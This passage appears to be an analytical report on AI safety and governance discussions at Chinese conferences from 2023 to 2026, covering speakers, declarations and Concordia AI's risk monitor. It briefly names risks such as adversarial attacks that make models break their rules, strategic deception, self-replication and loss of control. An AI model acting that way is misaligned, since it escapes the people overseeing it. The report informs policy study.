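The Beijing speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, and from Chinese universities and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) itself. Concordia AI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks and wanted Chinese researchers to contribute to technical alignment work. Alignment is a sensible place to start, because a method that keeps one country's systems under control also protects everyone else. But some methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, make models more useful as well as safer, so sharing them can help a competitor.

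Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that spring, explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than he had thought and why people would find it hard to control. In his talks that year he often pointed out that copies of a digital model can pool what each has learned almost at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly through language. This is a better argument for rapid progress than Musk's ratio of computing power to brains, since it gives a way for machines to learn faster than people.

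Huang Tiejun, the head of BAAI, also spoke about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than people. He argued that too little was known about how to build safe AI for anyone to close the discussion. This argument counts against both those who dismissed the danger and those who thought they had already solved it.

Andrew Yao and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests. People want incompatible things, so even a perfectly obedient system would need a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. They also discussed how countries could cooperate before an arms race over AGI began. Once a country believes it is in a race, it has a reason to cut back on safety work.

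At WAIC a month later, Yao talked about robots instead. He probably still worried about an arms race, but the opening of a trade fair was a less natural place to raise it than the Beijing event, where the organisers had set aside a day for the subject.

### What China signed at Bletchley

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China took part and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them as intended. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies to deal with them.

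The declaration set no limits on any model and was not binding. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies to test new models for dangerous abilities. China had endorsed the declaration's description of the danger but did not join the testing agreement, so it accepted no procedure for checking its own companies' models.

Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government, cited the declaration alongside China's own Global AI Governance Initiative when he opened the WAIC forum in July 2024. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI. The report's chair, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, presented its interim findings at the same forum.

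### Hong Kong, December 2023

Five weeks after Bletchley, thirteen guests spoke at the Hong Kong session. The guiding question for the first half of the programme was what scientists and AI developers could do to support frontier AI safety and governance. The question for the second half was how national policymakers and the international community could work together to spread the benefits of frontier AI and reduce its risks.

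In his opening remarks, Zhang Bo repeated his complaint from Shanghai about unreliable models and added that governance had to prevent their misuse. He wanted a "third generation" of AI, built on theories that would make it robust and interpretable.

Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published in September. The policy defines AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a model that reaches a higher level needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. If the protection is not ready, the company is supposed to not proceed until it is. Sellitto said the burden of ensuring safety grows as models become more capable.

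People can accept this scheme without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive, because the stricter duties begin only when a test result triggers them. The scheme therefore depends on reliable tests. According to Concordia AI, participants in the panel discussion that followed strongly agreed that evaluations were important but said that existing methods had limitations. Anthropic also wrote the levels itself and decided which one each of its models had reached.

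Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, accepted that open-sourcing had benefits but warned that frontier models might not be suitable for it. He argued that neither a fully open nor a fully closed approach guaranteed safety, so some form of oversight was needed either way. LeCun had told WAIC that only open source could make AI platforms safe. That claim conflicts with Ó hÉigeartaigh's position because it leaves no room for a model that is too dangerous to publish. LeCun's worry about concentrated power is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's position, since a government could promote open models in general and still keep the most dangerous ones from release.

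Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, predicted that aligning AI models would eventually take more computing power than training them, so he wanted more spending on alignment. Some participants thought that frontier AI favoured attackers over defenders and that several layers of defence would be necessary.

Much of the second half was about rivalry between countries. Angela Zhang, a law scholar at the University of Hong Kong, said geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate AI too little. She and Chen Qi of Tsinghua agreed that political rhetoric had to shift from subjects such as export controls to common interests. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist from Shanghai, argued that technical alignment could not replace oversight by a range of outside parties, including independent auditors.

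At the close, Concordia AI released a draft report in Chinese, *Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety*, written with two Tsinghua institutes and the governance centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The report listed practices that frontier developers could adopt and relevant policies in China and abroad. Like the WAIC 2023 documents, it was voluntary, but written for the companies building the most capable models.

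### Shanghai, July 2024

WAIC had become more political by the time the forum was held there. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening ceremony on 4 July 2024, and the city's party secretary announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The forum took place the next day and covered safety research, safety testing, safety guidance (mainly national policy) and international cooperation.

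In the research session, Bengio described the shortcomings of current methods for reducing AI risks and called for risk thresholds, early warning and AI that is safe by design. Dawn Song said existing alignment methods were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model break its rules. She was more hopeful about activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a network while it runs to alter its behaviour in a chosen way.

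Song and three Chinese researchers who also worked on making models safer then agreed in a panel discussion that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe, Concordia AI reported. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, whose group had released the Beaver tools in 2023, was particularly worried about systems that could copy or improve themselves. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted ways to detect harmful behaviour from within the model, because an AI agent in an open environment can meet situations that no test has covered.

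The testing session showed that methods were still unsettled. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommended measuring "marginal risk," meaning how much more harm someone could do with an AI system than with, say, a web search. He also wanted testers to examine whole systems as well as the models inside them. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said understanding of large-model risks was still limited and asked for more rigorous tools. Wei Kai of CAICT argued that independent testers provide a public good and can lower the cost of safety for industry, though his own institute does this kind of testing.

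Several speakers suggested how much effort should go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed devoting 10 per cent of AI research and development to it. The law professor Ji Weidong supported one third. Zhou, by then the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said at the conference that only 1 per cent of investment went to safety, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). By that estimate, Zhang was proposing roughly a tenfold increase.

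A quota like Zhang's is easy to check in a budget, but a company could meet it without spending anything on loss-of-control risks. 安全 covers both safety and security, so the company could count data protection and content filters towards the 10 per cent. Zhang also proposed tiered governance and clear red lines for the development and use of AI, which would partly address this problem.

Zhou's own proposal, the "45-degree law", was that AI safety should advance about as fast as capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. His colleague Wang Yingchun described the ratio as approximately one to one. The two axes have no common unit, so without agreed thresholds any company could claim to be on the diagonal. Researchers can count the tasks a model completes, but safety depends partly on rare failures that nobody has seen yet.

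Speakers disagreed about what the United States and China should try first. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, presented a framework convention, in which countries would agree on general principles and then negotiate detailed protocols. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought national leaders might find it hard to agree on AI safety straight away, so he wanted "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". Technical and policy experts from both countries would compare best practices, each country would make its own systems safer, and a high-level agreement might come later.

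Sheehan's approach requires little trust and suits risks that each country already wants to avoid for its own sake, such as a Chinese company losing control of its own model. It is less suited to a race, because a country that believes safety measures will slow it down may skip them unless it can see its rival taking them too. An agreement with some means of checking compliance is worth having in that situation. Cass-Beggs warned that people were probably underestimating the pace of AI, which would leave less time to take steps in Sheehan's order.

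### The growth of safety sessions at WAIC

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when the conference had more than 100 smaller forums in total. The subject became more prominent in the programme in 2025. One of the three main forums in 2024 was about global AI governance, but a three-hour plenary on "Development and Safety" in 2025 was the first main forum or plenary to focus explicitly on safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association organised the plenary. The association is a network of universities and state institutes that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

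Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned the plenary that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That danger does not appear in the reports of the 2023 governance forums. At the main forum, the engineer Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, said that AI that directs its own training could exceed people's ability to predict or control it.

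The plenary also released a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The new version added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", without defining them, and removed a reference to AI agents and robots. Five more companies signed, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, was missing from the second round.

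The Shanghai AI Laboratory had meanwhile made the 45-degree law more specific. It and Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against them. This gives outsiders something to check, but it does not produce a one-to-one ratio.

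### July 2026

Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time in 2026 and gave the keynote on 17 July. He called for early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *Forum*, DigiChina's collection of comments on the speech, the China analyst Rebecca Arcesati wrote that Xi had made his first known reference to loss of control (失控) specifically in AI. She doubted that this showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity.

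Two days later Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. According to CCTV News's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), more than 20 experts took part in the forum, which had three themes: monitoring frontier risks, loss of control and emergencies involving AI agents, and risk management around the world. The speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Bengio said safeguards might still be improving more slowly than AI's abilities, which were growing fastest in areas such as programming, scientific research and autonomous action.

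Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University said that people were used to finding a single flaw and patching it, but an AI agent combines a model with data, tools, permissions and business processes, and a fault in any of these can spread to the others. Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) also reported experts' view that one test before release was no longer enough and that safety checks had to continue while an agent was running.

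The forum's main product was a new version of Concordia AI's risk monitor, which covers more than 80 models from 16 companies. It tracks cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI also released a database of over 200 safety tests and a draft report on emergency response. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

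Open-sourcing was still in dispute. Xi encouraged it in his keynote, and at a WAIC forum on science the same day, Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Cambridge, said the real question was how to open models. He suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data and having cloud providers check the identity of users seeking access to high-risk abilities, according to Science and Technology Daily's *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (2026). Removing the data would still protect a model after people downloaded it, but the identity checks would fail once someone ran a copy on their own machines.

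Yao returned to the dangers of AI at a closed-door meeting of more than 70 participants on 18 July. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), he listed misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and argued for open methods and reproducible tests. Participants in another session that week made a proposal close to Sheehan's idea, that countries keep their own laws but share a vocabulary for AI incidents and recognise each other's tests. They cited the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies, still adversaries, set rules for avoiding incidents at sea.

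There is no known count of safety forums for 2026 comparable to those for 2024 and 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference had 158 forums in all. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* found that AI applications and computing power were the most common subjects.

The companies building the models seem to have changed less than the conference programme. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as complying with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people at the conference told them that American chip restrictions made this worse, because labs short of computing power had less to spare for testing. That may well be true, but the argument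 also suits companies that want more chips, and a lab that got them could just as easily use them to train a larger model.
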